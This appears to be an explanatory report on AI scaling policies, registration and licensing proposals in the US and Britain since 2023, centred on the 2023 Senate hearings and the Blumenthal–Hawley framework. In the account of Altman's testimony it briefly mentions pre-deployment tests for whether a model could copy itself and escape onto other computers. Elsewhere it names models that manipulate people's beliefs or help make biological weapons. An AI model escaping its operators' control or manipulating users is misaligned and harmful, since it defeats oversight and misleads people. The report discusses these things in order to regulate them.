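# Voluntary scaling policies and licensing proposals for advanced AI in the United States and Britain since 2023

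## What a scaling policy, a registration rule and a licence each require

A scaling policy is a rule that an AI developer writes for itself. The developer states which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and when it will pause if the safeguards are missing. A licensing regime is a law that bars developers from training or releasing certain models without permission from a public body, which can refuse or withdraw that permission. Both ideas took shape in the United States and Britain within months of each other in 2023, and some companies backed both. People still disagree about whether developers offered their own rules as a complement to a law or as a reason not to pass one.

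In the spring of 2023 neither the United States nor Britain had a law aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, official tracking of large pools of computing power, and a system of auditing and certification. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a briefing for Congress, counted at least 40 bills touching on AI by June, none of them enacted. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung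 and colleagues, 2023) cited a white paper in which the British government proposed a central function to monitor AI and its regulation.

### Five instruments, from weakest to strongest

Legislators, researchers and companies put forward five main instruments. These differ most in whether an official can stop a model beforehand, but also in who writes the standard and who checks that it is met.

| Instrument | Who sets the standard | Who judges compliance | Can the state say no beforehand? | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
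| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling policy | The developer | The developer, plus any outside reviewers it invites | No | Criticism and lost trust |
| Registration | Legislature or agency, by defining what belongs on the register | An agency, which checks the filing | No | Fines or other penalties; in many AI proposals, a ban on running the unregistered model |
| Reporting requirement | Government, by specifying the information it wants | An agency, mostly from the firm's own figures | No | Penalties fixed in the law |
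| Mandatory audit | The law, or a standards body it relies on | An auditor, ideally under a regulator's eye | Not unless the law makes a clean audit a condition of release | Penalties for skipping the audit; the price of failing it varies |
| Licence | An agency acting under a statute | The same agency, before and after approval | Yes | Penalties for unlicensed activity, and loss of any licence it holds |

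Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. The general design owes much to METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* gives the example of a model that tests show could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer must not deploy the model, even inside the company, without controls that reliably keep every user from getting that help. It also needs security good enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone could use to run a copy. Until it has that security, it must protect the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that ability.

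METR wanted a policy to cover five things: limits (the test results that count as dangerous), protections (the necessary safeguards), evaluation (the testing procedure), response (the readiness to pause) and accountability (a way for others to check that the company keeps its promises). Accountability is especially important because the developer writes the limits, runs the tests and can amend the document. METR also suggested an escape clause that would, in some circumstances, let a developer keep scaling if it considers its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and has exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe.

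A system can remain voluntary even when government testers take part. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with developers and has no statutory mandate to do so, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A registration rule makes it compulsory to tell the government that a model or training run exists. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare this to ticking a box, because the agency learns about the activity and can respond if something goes wrong, but does not deliberate over whether to allow it. Most of the proposals they reviewed called for a government database of developers and models, listing each model's architecture, size, training process and training data. Penalties for failing to register can be severe. Under American law, for example, a person who wilfully works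 as an agent of a foreign principal without registering faces up to five years in prison.

A reporting requirement goes further, covering test results, security measures or accidents. It need not set a standard for those results, in which case a developer that reports alarming ones accurately and on time has complied. The rule's value therefore depends on what officials can do with the information and whether they can verify it. They mostly cannot verify reports of training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that American, European and British rules all rely on figures reported by developers themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Legal penalties do not guarantee compliance either. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample broke federal reporting rules. Late reports could cost a sponsor thousands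 of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

An audit deals with the problem of truthfulness by sending someone to look. Who that someone is matters a lot. A company's own employees can audit its models, and a customer can audit a supplier, but "third-party audit" means a check by a body that is neither the developer nor its regulator. In the sense Guha and colleagues borrow from financial accounting, such a body is independent only if it takes no money from the company apart from the audit fee. (A stricter test would rule out the fee as well.)

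Auditors also need a standard to audit against. For public companies in the United States, one organisation writes the accounting rules and another writes the rules for auditors, but in 2023 nobody had settled how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. New York City had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it required bias audits of hiring software. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city twice delayed enforcing it amid requests to clarify what the audits involved. Even so, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin included independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill for advanced AI that they introduced in July 2026, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

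Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an agency permits it. For example, a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) details of the vaccine, the manufacturer, the laboratory and clinical studies, and the draft label. It then waits while officials review the file and, in some cases, inspect the manufacturer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, outlined AI licences to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the hearing.

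Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the vaccine case, from a licence to develop one at all. The main reasons they gave for a development licence were that thieves can steal a model before its release and that a company can make heavy use of a model it never releases. Such a licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could be excessive.

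An approval test is harder to design for a general-purpose AI model than for a vaccine. A vaccine trial measures how well the vaccine serves its stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose when it reaches the regulator. Guha and colleagues therefore doubt that an agency could write a good approval standard without knowing how people will use the model. Developers also update their models constantly, so the agency would have to decide which updates need fresh approval.

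A rule's name is a poor guide to what it requires, and it is safer to ask whether an official can refuse permission. American pesticide "registration" is in effect a licence, because it involves a cost-benefit review that the product can fail. A reporting duty can also become so expensive that only a few firms can afford to operate under it. Federal officials in the United States have had no general power to refuse frontier models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Three months later, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a draft bill to include the power to refuse models.

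### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A government has to specify which models its rule covers, whichever instrument it picks. Most proposals since 2023 have based this on the amount of computation used to train a model, what the model can do, or both.

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs in order to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one week's running comes to

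312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the hardware for a run of that size would cost about $70 million, using optimistic price assumptions and excluding staff costs.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the European threshold is in force, the American one lapsed when the order was revoked, and Britain has no statutory threshold. A capability threshold is a specified dangerous ability, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, that triggers a rule once a model shows it. METR based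 its design for scaling policies on capability thresholds.

Compute is a practical measure for regulators because developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the figure before they start, and the companies that rent out the chips can verify it without seeing the model. But it measures danger only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, with exceptions at every step. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" for this reason.

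A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but a model must be built before anyone can test it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. A model's capabilities can also change after the test, when a user gives it new tools or trains it further. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that any threshold is a sharp boundary, while most risks rise gradually.

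Training compute has also become a less reliable filter. Heim and Koessler expected its link to risk to weaken slowly, as better algorithms got more out of each operation. Ansari argues that at the frontier the link has already failed, because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴, well below both the American and the European thresholds. This is a serious problem for a law that uses training compute alone to decide whom it covers, but it matters less for a policy based on capability tests, provided the testers let the model use the extra computation too.

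### Complement or substitute

A voluntary policy complements law if the company adopting it means it to work alongside law or prepare for it. It substitutes for law if the company offers it as a reason not to legislate, or if it leads legislators not to act. The second can happen without anyone intending it, because legislators may look at what companies have promised and decide that the problem is already being dealt with.

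METR argued in 2023 that scaling policies complement regulation because they give everyone practice. Companies find out which tests work and which safeguards they can deliver, and a later regulator can borrow the methods and hire people who have used them. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar argument, adding that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models. METR edited its page a month after publication because some readers worried that it presented scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the revised text, METR denies that it intended this.

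One kind of evidence is what developers said about regulation in testimony, blog posts and submissions to governments, including denials and endorsements of this sort. Another is the policies themselves, which can commit a company to outside checks and a real pause, or leave it free to rewrite the rules alone. A third is whether companies supported binding rules, tried to narrow them or fought them when they were proposed.

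A company's public statements and its documents might not match for several reasons, not all of which involve bad faith. Endorsing licences in general commits a company to very little while no bill exists. A bill sets a particular threshold, agency and penalties, and a company can sincerely want licensing and still think a given bill is bad. Competition also contributes to the mismatch. A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a rival, so it has reason to ask for a law that binds everybody while promising less in its own policy. METR's escape clause exists for that situation.

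A company may also support a binding rule out of self-interest. Guha and colleagues consider licensing especially prone to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it regulates, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. They note that in American health care, lobbying by physicians' groups is associated with a higher chance that a state will require licences. A large AI developer that calls for licensing may be worried about its models, may believe that it can afford to comply and its competitors cannot, or both.

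## Developers ask the US Senate for licensing, May to July 2023

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of several planned hearings on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI of the time. Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", in the wording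 of Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript published that day.

### Altman's proposal

Altman brought up licensing in his opening statement. He suggested that the government combine licensing with testing requirements, and apply them to both the development and the release of models above some threshold of capability. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pressed him on it. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, Graham pointed out, so should AI tools need one too? Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also agreed that a new agency should issue the licences and be able to take them away, even if that put a company out of business. (He would give the Senate very different advice in 2025.)

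Altman went into more detail when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". He would first create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and make sure that licensees complied with safety standards. The standards would focus on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he would require independent audits by experts outside both the company and the agency to determine whether a model met the thresholds. Kennedy asked if Altman would be qualified to administer these rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

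The proposal was demanding because it combined a licence with a mandatory audit and applied to development as well as release. Its practical effect would have depended on which models it covered, and Altman was much less definite about that.

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cope with the vastness of the technology. Altman answered that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. He said that this might take a long time. His scheme would therefore not have covered GPT-4 or anything else OpenAI was then selling. It would have applied to OpenAI early if the company stayed in the lead, but endorsing it in May 2023 required very little of the company.

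Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, then asked Altman to define what a law would cover. He said the easiest way would be to set a compute threshold, which officials would have to move as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pushed for examples, Altman named a model that can persuade people or manipulate their behaviour and beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

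Altman's persuasion example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Marcus had already told the senators about research, then unpublished, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If 2023 models could do that, a persuasion threshold without a number might have covered some of them. Altman was answering without preparation and had asked to send a considered answer later. Even so, the exchange showed that a licensing law would depend heavily on how it defined the threshold, and nobody at the hearing had a definition.

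Hawley asked the witnesses about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had called for in March. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He said the important things were audits, red teaming (getting people to attack or misuse a model to find its faults) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it, and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. But he expected that developers would at some point find something they did not understand and would need to stop. Companies later built their scaling policies on this idea of a conditional pause, but Altman did not say what finding would trigger one or who would decide. Marcus had signed the letter, though he took it "spiritually, not literally" and wanted a moratorium on mass deployment instead.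 Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, doubted that anyone would pause.

### "Licensing or registration"

Altman asked for less in his written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023). He recommended "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities, together with incentives for full compliance. Because of the "or", Congress could have claimed to follow OpenAI's written advice by only setting up a register, with no power to refuse a model. Incentives are also much milder than the threat of closure that Altman accepted from Graham.

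The written statement was firm on other points, calling for internal and external testing before release and for publication of the results. It also proposed that a broad range of experts and organisations help write and update the safety standards. They would bring technical knowledge that a new agency would lack, but developers would presumably be among those consulted about their own rules.

A single "or" is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted, and its next statement supported licensing more clearly. In *Questions for the Record*, written answers dated 22 June, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements". These would apply to future generations of the most capable foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built), if they were likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe. Disclosure would let policymakers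 see what was coming and design better rules. Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. Altman compared this with the licences that governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

The answers did not settle how to define the covered models or how to avoid burdening smaller firms, though senators had raised both questions with him in person five weeks earlier. OpenAI had become clearer since May about the principle of licensing but had made little progress on how to draft the rules.

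### Marcus and Montgomery

Marcus wanted something closer to the way the FDA approves drugs. A company would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the benefits of its product outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would then examine it. He did not want to stop research and could accept releases to a million or even ten million people, but he thought somebody should check a product before it went to 100 million. After release, an agency would monitor products and could recall them. Hendrix also reports that Marcus told Durbin the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI, because there were so many risks and the information was so hard to keep up with.

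This scheme could have covered the popular chatbots of 2023, which Altman's would not have. But a rule triggered by 100 million users would at first miss a new program like Auto-GPT, which Marcus said frightened him, because such a program starts with few users and may have no company behind it. Auto-GPT gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. An outside developer had built it as open-source software within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT. An FDA-style review would also face Guha and colleagues' objection that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to judge it by.

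Before any company had published a scaling policy, Marcus argued against relying on companies' own promises. He told the senators that the large technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He said OpenAI had begun with the aim of benefiting humanity without needing to make money, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. He said Altman's fears were sincere, but he worried that others can buy a company or change its direction, whatever its founders believe.

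Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Congress would define the riskiest uses and put the strictest rules on them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects and test it for bias. Much of this could rest on existing law. She pointed out that a company that discriminates in granting credit or hiring is already responsible, whether a person or a tool made the decision. She praised the European Union's draft AI Act for taking a similar approach.

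When Graham asked if there should be a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." She thought existing regulators could act sooner on present harms. Her opposition weakened as the hearing went on. She told Graham that some tools might need a licence, agreed with Chris Coons of Delaware that existing agencies lacked resources and powers, and answered "Oh, absolutely" when Booker asked if she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency.

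Hirono identified the weakness in regulating AI by use. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator cannot classify tools as safe or dangerous by their purpose. Rules on use work well when someone deploys a system for a known purpose, such as screening job applicants, but badly for an ability like designing a pathogen, because a person misusing a model that way will not file an impact assessment. Licensing has the opposite weakness, because an agency that examines a model before release cannot foresee most of the ordinary settings in which its use might treat people unfairly. The two approaches address different harms, and a legislature could adopt both.

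### Who would gain from a licence

Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, had already introduced a bill for a digital regulator in the House and wanted to try again in the Senate. He asked the witnesses what could go wrong with such an agency. Altman said that regulation might slow American industry so much that China or another country overtook it, and that it might impose burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus also feared regulatory capture, with an agency that appeared to act but achieved little except keeping small players out.

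Hawley objected more bluntly that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to regulate. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead, under a new federal right of action. Altman thought that people could already sue. Marcus replied that the law had gaps and that litigation can take a decade or more. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are poorly suited to the catastrophic risks that licensing was meant to prevent, although the threat of a large enough award can change behaviour in advance.

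Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies "will run circles around them" unless the agencies have money and scientists of their own. An agency without these would depend on the developers to explain their own models, and might come to share the developers' view of the risks even if no one lobbied it.

Altman defended his proposal by pointing to the threshold, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Startups, independent researchers and open-source developers (who publish their models for anyone to use and adapt) would face some rules but no intensive licensing. He accepted that only a few companies would have the resources to train models at the frontier, and saw an advantage in this because the government would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus was much less comfortable with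 so few companies having so much influence over what people believe, and spoke of a "technocracy combined with oligarchy".

A high threshold answers much of the objection, because it spares hobbyists, academics and most small firms. It does less for a startup trying to reach the frontier, which would need its first licence just as it began to compete with OpenAI. It also does little for open-source work on the most capable models. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so an agency that relies on withdrawing licences would have good reason to refuse such a release.

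How much a licence would entrench the leading companies also depends on the other barriers rivals face. The hardware for a frontier training run is already so expensive that the cost of applying would seldom deter a rival. Delays and officials' discretion to refuse a licence could matter more. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one personal motive for shutting out competitors, but the company and its investors still stood to gain from having fewer of them.

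### What OpenAI and Microsoft published, and where Google and Meta stood

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short proposal for governing systems far more capable than those he had discussed in the Senate. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would deal with existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. The co-founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability.

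Altman had mentioned the IAEA at the hearing too. He admitted that calling for a global regulator sounded naive, but argued that the chip supply chain and American power over the companies let the United States set standards that other countries would have to work with.

The co-founders wanted companies and open-source projects working below the threshold to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. But they did not say where the threshold should fall, and Quartz pointed out in *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* that it was unclear which models would escape regulation. This left open whether OpenAI wanted a licence for its next model or for one that might be a decade away.

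Microsoft followed on 25 May with a more detailed proposal by its president, Brad Smith. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) split the technology into three layers, each with its own rules. For applications, courts and existing agencies would mostly enforce current laws. For highly capable foundation models, a new agency would write regulations and issue licences. Operators of the data centres where companies train and run those models would have their own duties. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, could run only in licensed data centres, where the operator could apply a second set of "safety brakes" if the first failed. Smith combined IBM's preference for regulating uses with Altman's licence for the most capable models.

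Smith also adapted a banking rule that requires institutions to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Under his version, the developer of a powerful model would have to know which cloud it was running on, and the company dealing directly with users would have to know their identities in sensitive cases. Labels would let the public recognise AI-generated content. In a speech at a conference of techUK, a British trade body, Smith compared powerful models with aeroplanes, buses and cars. He said the models would probably have to pass a safety review before deployment and should probably get a licence, according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*.

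The blueprint endorsed Altman's call for a new agency, as MediaPost reported in *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI*. Microsoft had put billions of dollars and large amounts of cloud computing into OpenAI, a connection made in CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*, so its endorsement was weaker corroboration than an independent company's would have been. The plan to license data centres also raised the question of self-interest, because Microsoft already ran some of the largest and would find it easier than most companies to qualify. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) predicted that the proposal would be controversial because of fears of regulatory capture. When Blumenthal and Hawley published a specific licensing framework in September, Microsoft kept to its position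 and supported it in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

AI companies disagreed about licensing. In comments to the Commerce Department in June, Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement to a "Department of AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the federal government, would be the hub, and each sector's existing regulators would apply its advice. This was closer to IBM's position than to OpenAI's. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models on 18 July, free for most commercial uses, and argued that open release makes models safer because more people can look for faults. A requirement to get permission before release would have directly threatened that strategy, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft mainly sold access to models they kept on their own computers.

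### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI's position in Europe is a better test of what it would accept, because a bill already existed there. The draft AI Act put heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the previous year not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, arguing that the risk came from particular uses. On 24 May, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

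These positions are compatible. OpenAI asked for light rules on existing models in both Washington and Brussels, and in Washington it also asked for strict rules on much more capable ones. A company might take these positions because it believes that GPT-4 is fairly safe and its successors might not be, or because it finds it easy to support rules that are years away and resists those that are close. OpenAI's statements from these months fit both explanations, and observers could tell which is right only when a legislature tried to regulate the next generation of models.

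### Amodei asks for tests and audits

Blumenthal and Hawley held another hearing on 25 July. Their witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei's most urgent concern was biological weapons. Anthropic had been working with biosecurity experts to find out how much its models could help someone make one. Existing models could supply some of the harder steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI models could fill in all the missing pieces.

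In his prepared statement he mainly recommended a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models, and did not ask for licences by name. A model would have to pass rigorous safety tests before its developer could release it to the public, and the testers would include third parties and national security experts in government. He also wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the stored weights of finished models, and to fund research into measuring what AI systems can do, particularly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

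Amodei's recommendation was closer to a licence than its wording suggests, because an audit that a model must pass before release gives somebody the power to stop the release, which is the main thing a deployment licence does. Important differences remained. Altman had accepted an agency that could license development and take a company's licence away, while Amodei's recommendation dealt with the release of individual models. Under Amodei's recommendation, Congress could also have given the job to existing bodies. But Amodei was describing a danger two or three years away, so his tests would have started to matter much sooner than a licence required only as systems approached artificial general intelligence.

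### Voluntary steps before a law

The senators encouraged companies to act before Congress did. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks in May that the industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress", and Montgomery later agreed. Altman said in his opening statement that companies had a responsibility whatever Congress did. In his June answers, he saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing before deployment, tracing the origin of content, and trust and safety, even before new laws had taken full effect.

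In its proposal for an international authority, OpenAI suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then put the requirements into effect. OpenAI was explicitly arguing for voluntary rules as a complement to law, but its proposal included no deadline and nothing that would oblige a company that took the first step to support the second.

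Microsoft came closest to promising to support licensing. On 19 July, Microsoft (2023) published 14 voluntary commitments. The eighth was to support a licensing regime for highly capable models, and the fourteenth was to support a national registry of high-risk AI systems that the public could inspect. Microsoft also committed to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model of its own, and to have outside experts red-team such models before release.

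No developer had yet published a scaling policy. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was a description of its internal process, which it gave when Senator Kennedy asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI sent models to a safety board for closer review if they were likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than earlier ones, but not if they were similar to models already in use. For some risks, the company set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse. For others, staff judged whether their understanding of the risk was stable enough and whether the safeguards were sufficient. Altman called this a snapshot of a changing process and promised to publish more.

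The answer gave Kennedy no list of pass marks and no result that would make OpenAI stop training a model, so an outsider could not have used it to show that the company had broken its own rules. Anthropic published its scaling policy, the first document meant to fill that gap, eight weeks after Amodei testified.

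## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, September 2023

On 8 September 2023, less than four months after Altman asked their subcommittee to license advanced AI, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a one-page plan for doing so, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Its five parts deal with licensing, legal liability, exports, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The senators circulated it to attract comments and supporters before anyone drafted a bill. IAPP's *A view from DC* described it as measures that both senators would support, at least in principle, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) called its principles "a solid starting point".

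### Who would need a licence

The licensing requirement in the text published by Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The senators had combined Altman's May proposal to license the most capable models with IBM's competing proposal for stricter rules on risky uses.

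The senators gave GPT-4, which had been on sale for six months, as an example of a "sophisticated" model. A law that kept this example would have required OpenAI to get a licence for its main product, whereas Altman had wanted licences only for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. The senators did not say how to measure "sophisticated", so it was unclear whether they also meant somewhat weaker models, such as Meta's freely downloadable Llama 2.

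To get a licence, a company would register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. None of these conditions requires a model to achieve a particular result. A developer could test thoroughly, discover that its model helps people make a pathogen, and still meet the conditions as written. The senators presumably expected the regulator to refuse such a model, but they gave it no grounds for doing so. Altman's proposal was stricter on this point because he wanted models to pass specific tests.

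An independent oversight body would run the scheme. It could audit "companies seeking licenses", which read literally covers applicants but not firms that already hold a licence. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. It would monitor the technology and its economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture. The framework did not mention funding, although Blumenthal had warned in May that companies would outmanoeuvre an agency without resources and scientists of its own.

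### "License" and "register"

The heading of this part of the framework calls for a "licensing regime", but the sentence that defines which companies are covered would require them to "register" with the oversight body. The next sentence lists registration among the licensing requirements.

Whether a bill required a licence or only registration would have mattered a lot, because only a licence lets the agency keep a model off the market, either by refusing an application or by not acting on it. If the agency had too few staff, a registry would let models through unexamined, whereas licensing would delay every applicant.

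Readers interpreted the framework's registration and licensing requirements differently. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, assumed in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) that companies would have to apply for and receive a licence. In its client alert *Oversight of AI* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought they would register and also pursue a licence. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, described a licensing regime but explained its scope in terms of who would need to register.

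The framework fits a licensing interpretation better than a registration one. Setting conditions for applicants and auditing them would make little sense if the oversight body had to accept every filing, and Blumenthal told the subcommittee on 12 September that the plan was to establish a licensing regime. Still, a legislator who wanted a weaker bill could have kept the sentence on registration, dropped the conditions and claimed to be following the framework. OpenAI had left Congress the same option in its written testimony in May.

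### Lawsuits and the other parts

The framework would make AI companies liable for harm that licensing fails to prevent, including when their models breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court can recognise. The oversight body could take companies to court, and the people harmed could do so through a private right of action, which lets someone sue without waiting for an agency. This gives some protection against a weak or captured regulator, because a victim can bring a case that officials would rather avoid. Crowell & Moring thought it could produce a spate of lawsuits.

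The senators also wanted Congress to make clear that AI companies cannot use Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defense. Section 230 protects technology companies from liability for content that third parties post, and an AI company might argue that it also applies when a chatbot repeats something defamatory from the internet. If a court agreed, it could dismiss the case without considering whether the company had been careless, which would make the new right to sue much weaker. Congress would also directly ban some existing harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent.

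The senators did not say whether a licence would protect its holder in court. With that protection, one lenient decision by the regulator could block thousands of claims. Otherwise, a company might have to pay damages for releasing a model that the government had approved. The Center for AI Policy wanted strict liability, with no need to prove carelessness, once a model had caused more than $100 million in tangible damage. It argued that AI changes so fast that any detailed standard of careful conduct would be obsolete within a few years. Officials would have to keep rewriting licence conditions for the same reason, which is also an argument against relying on those conditions alone.

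The export part calls for controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and let them request human review. The senators listed these notice and review duties under "safety brakes", a term Microsoft had used in May for a way to shut down an AI system running infrastructure such as a power grid.

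### The hearing of 12 September

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee questioned three witnesses: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. That same day, Nvidia and seven other companies agreed to the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety, which the first companies had made in July.

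Smith strongly supported the framework. Microsoft, which had voluntary rules of its own, argued in its written testimony that the risks of highly capable models were too important, and too hard to foresee, to leave to "self-regulation alone". Smith suggested that a licensee might have to tell the regulator before starting a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and submit it to testing by inside and outside experts before release. Licensees and officials would share information, and friendly countries might recognise one another's safety evaluations. Microsoft again asked Congress to license the data centres as well.

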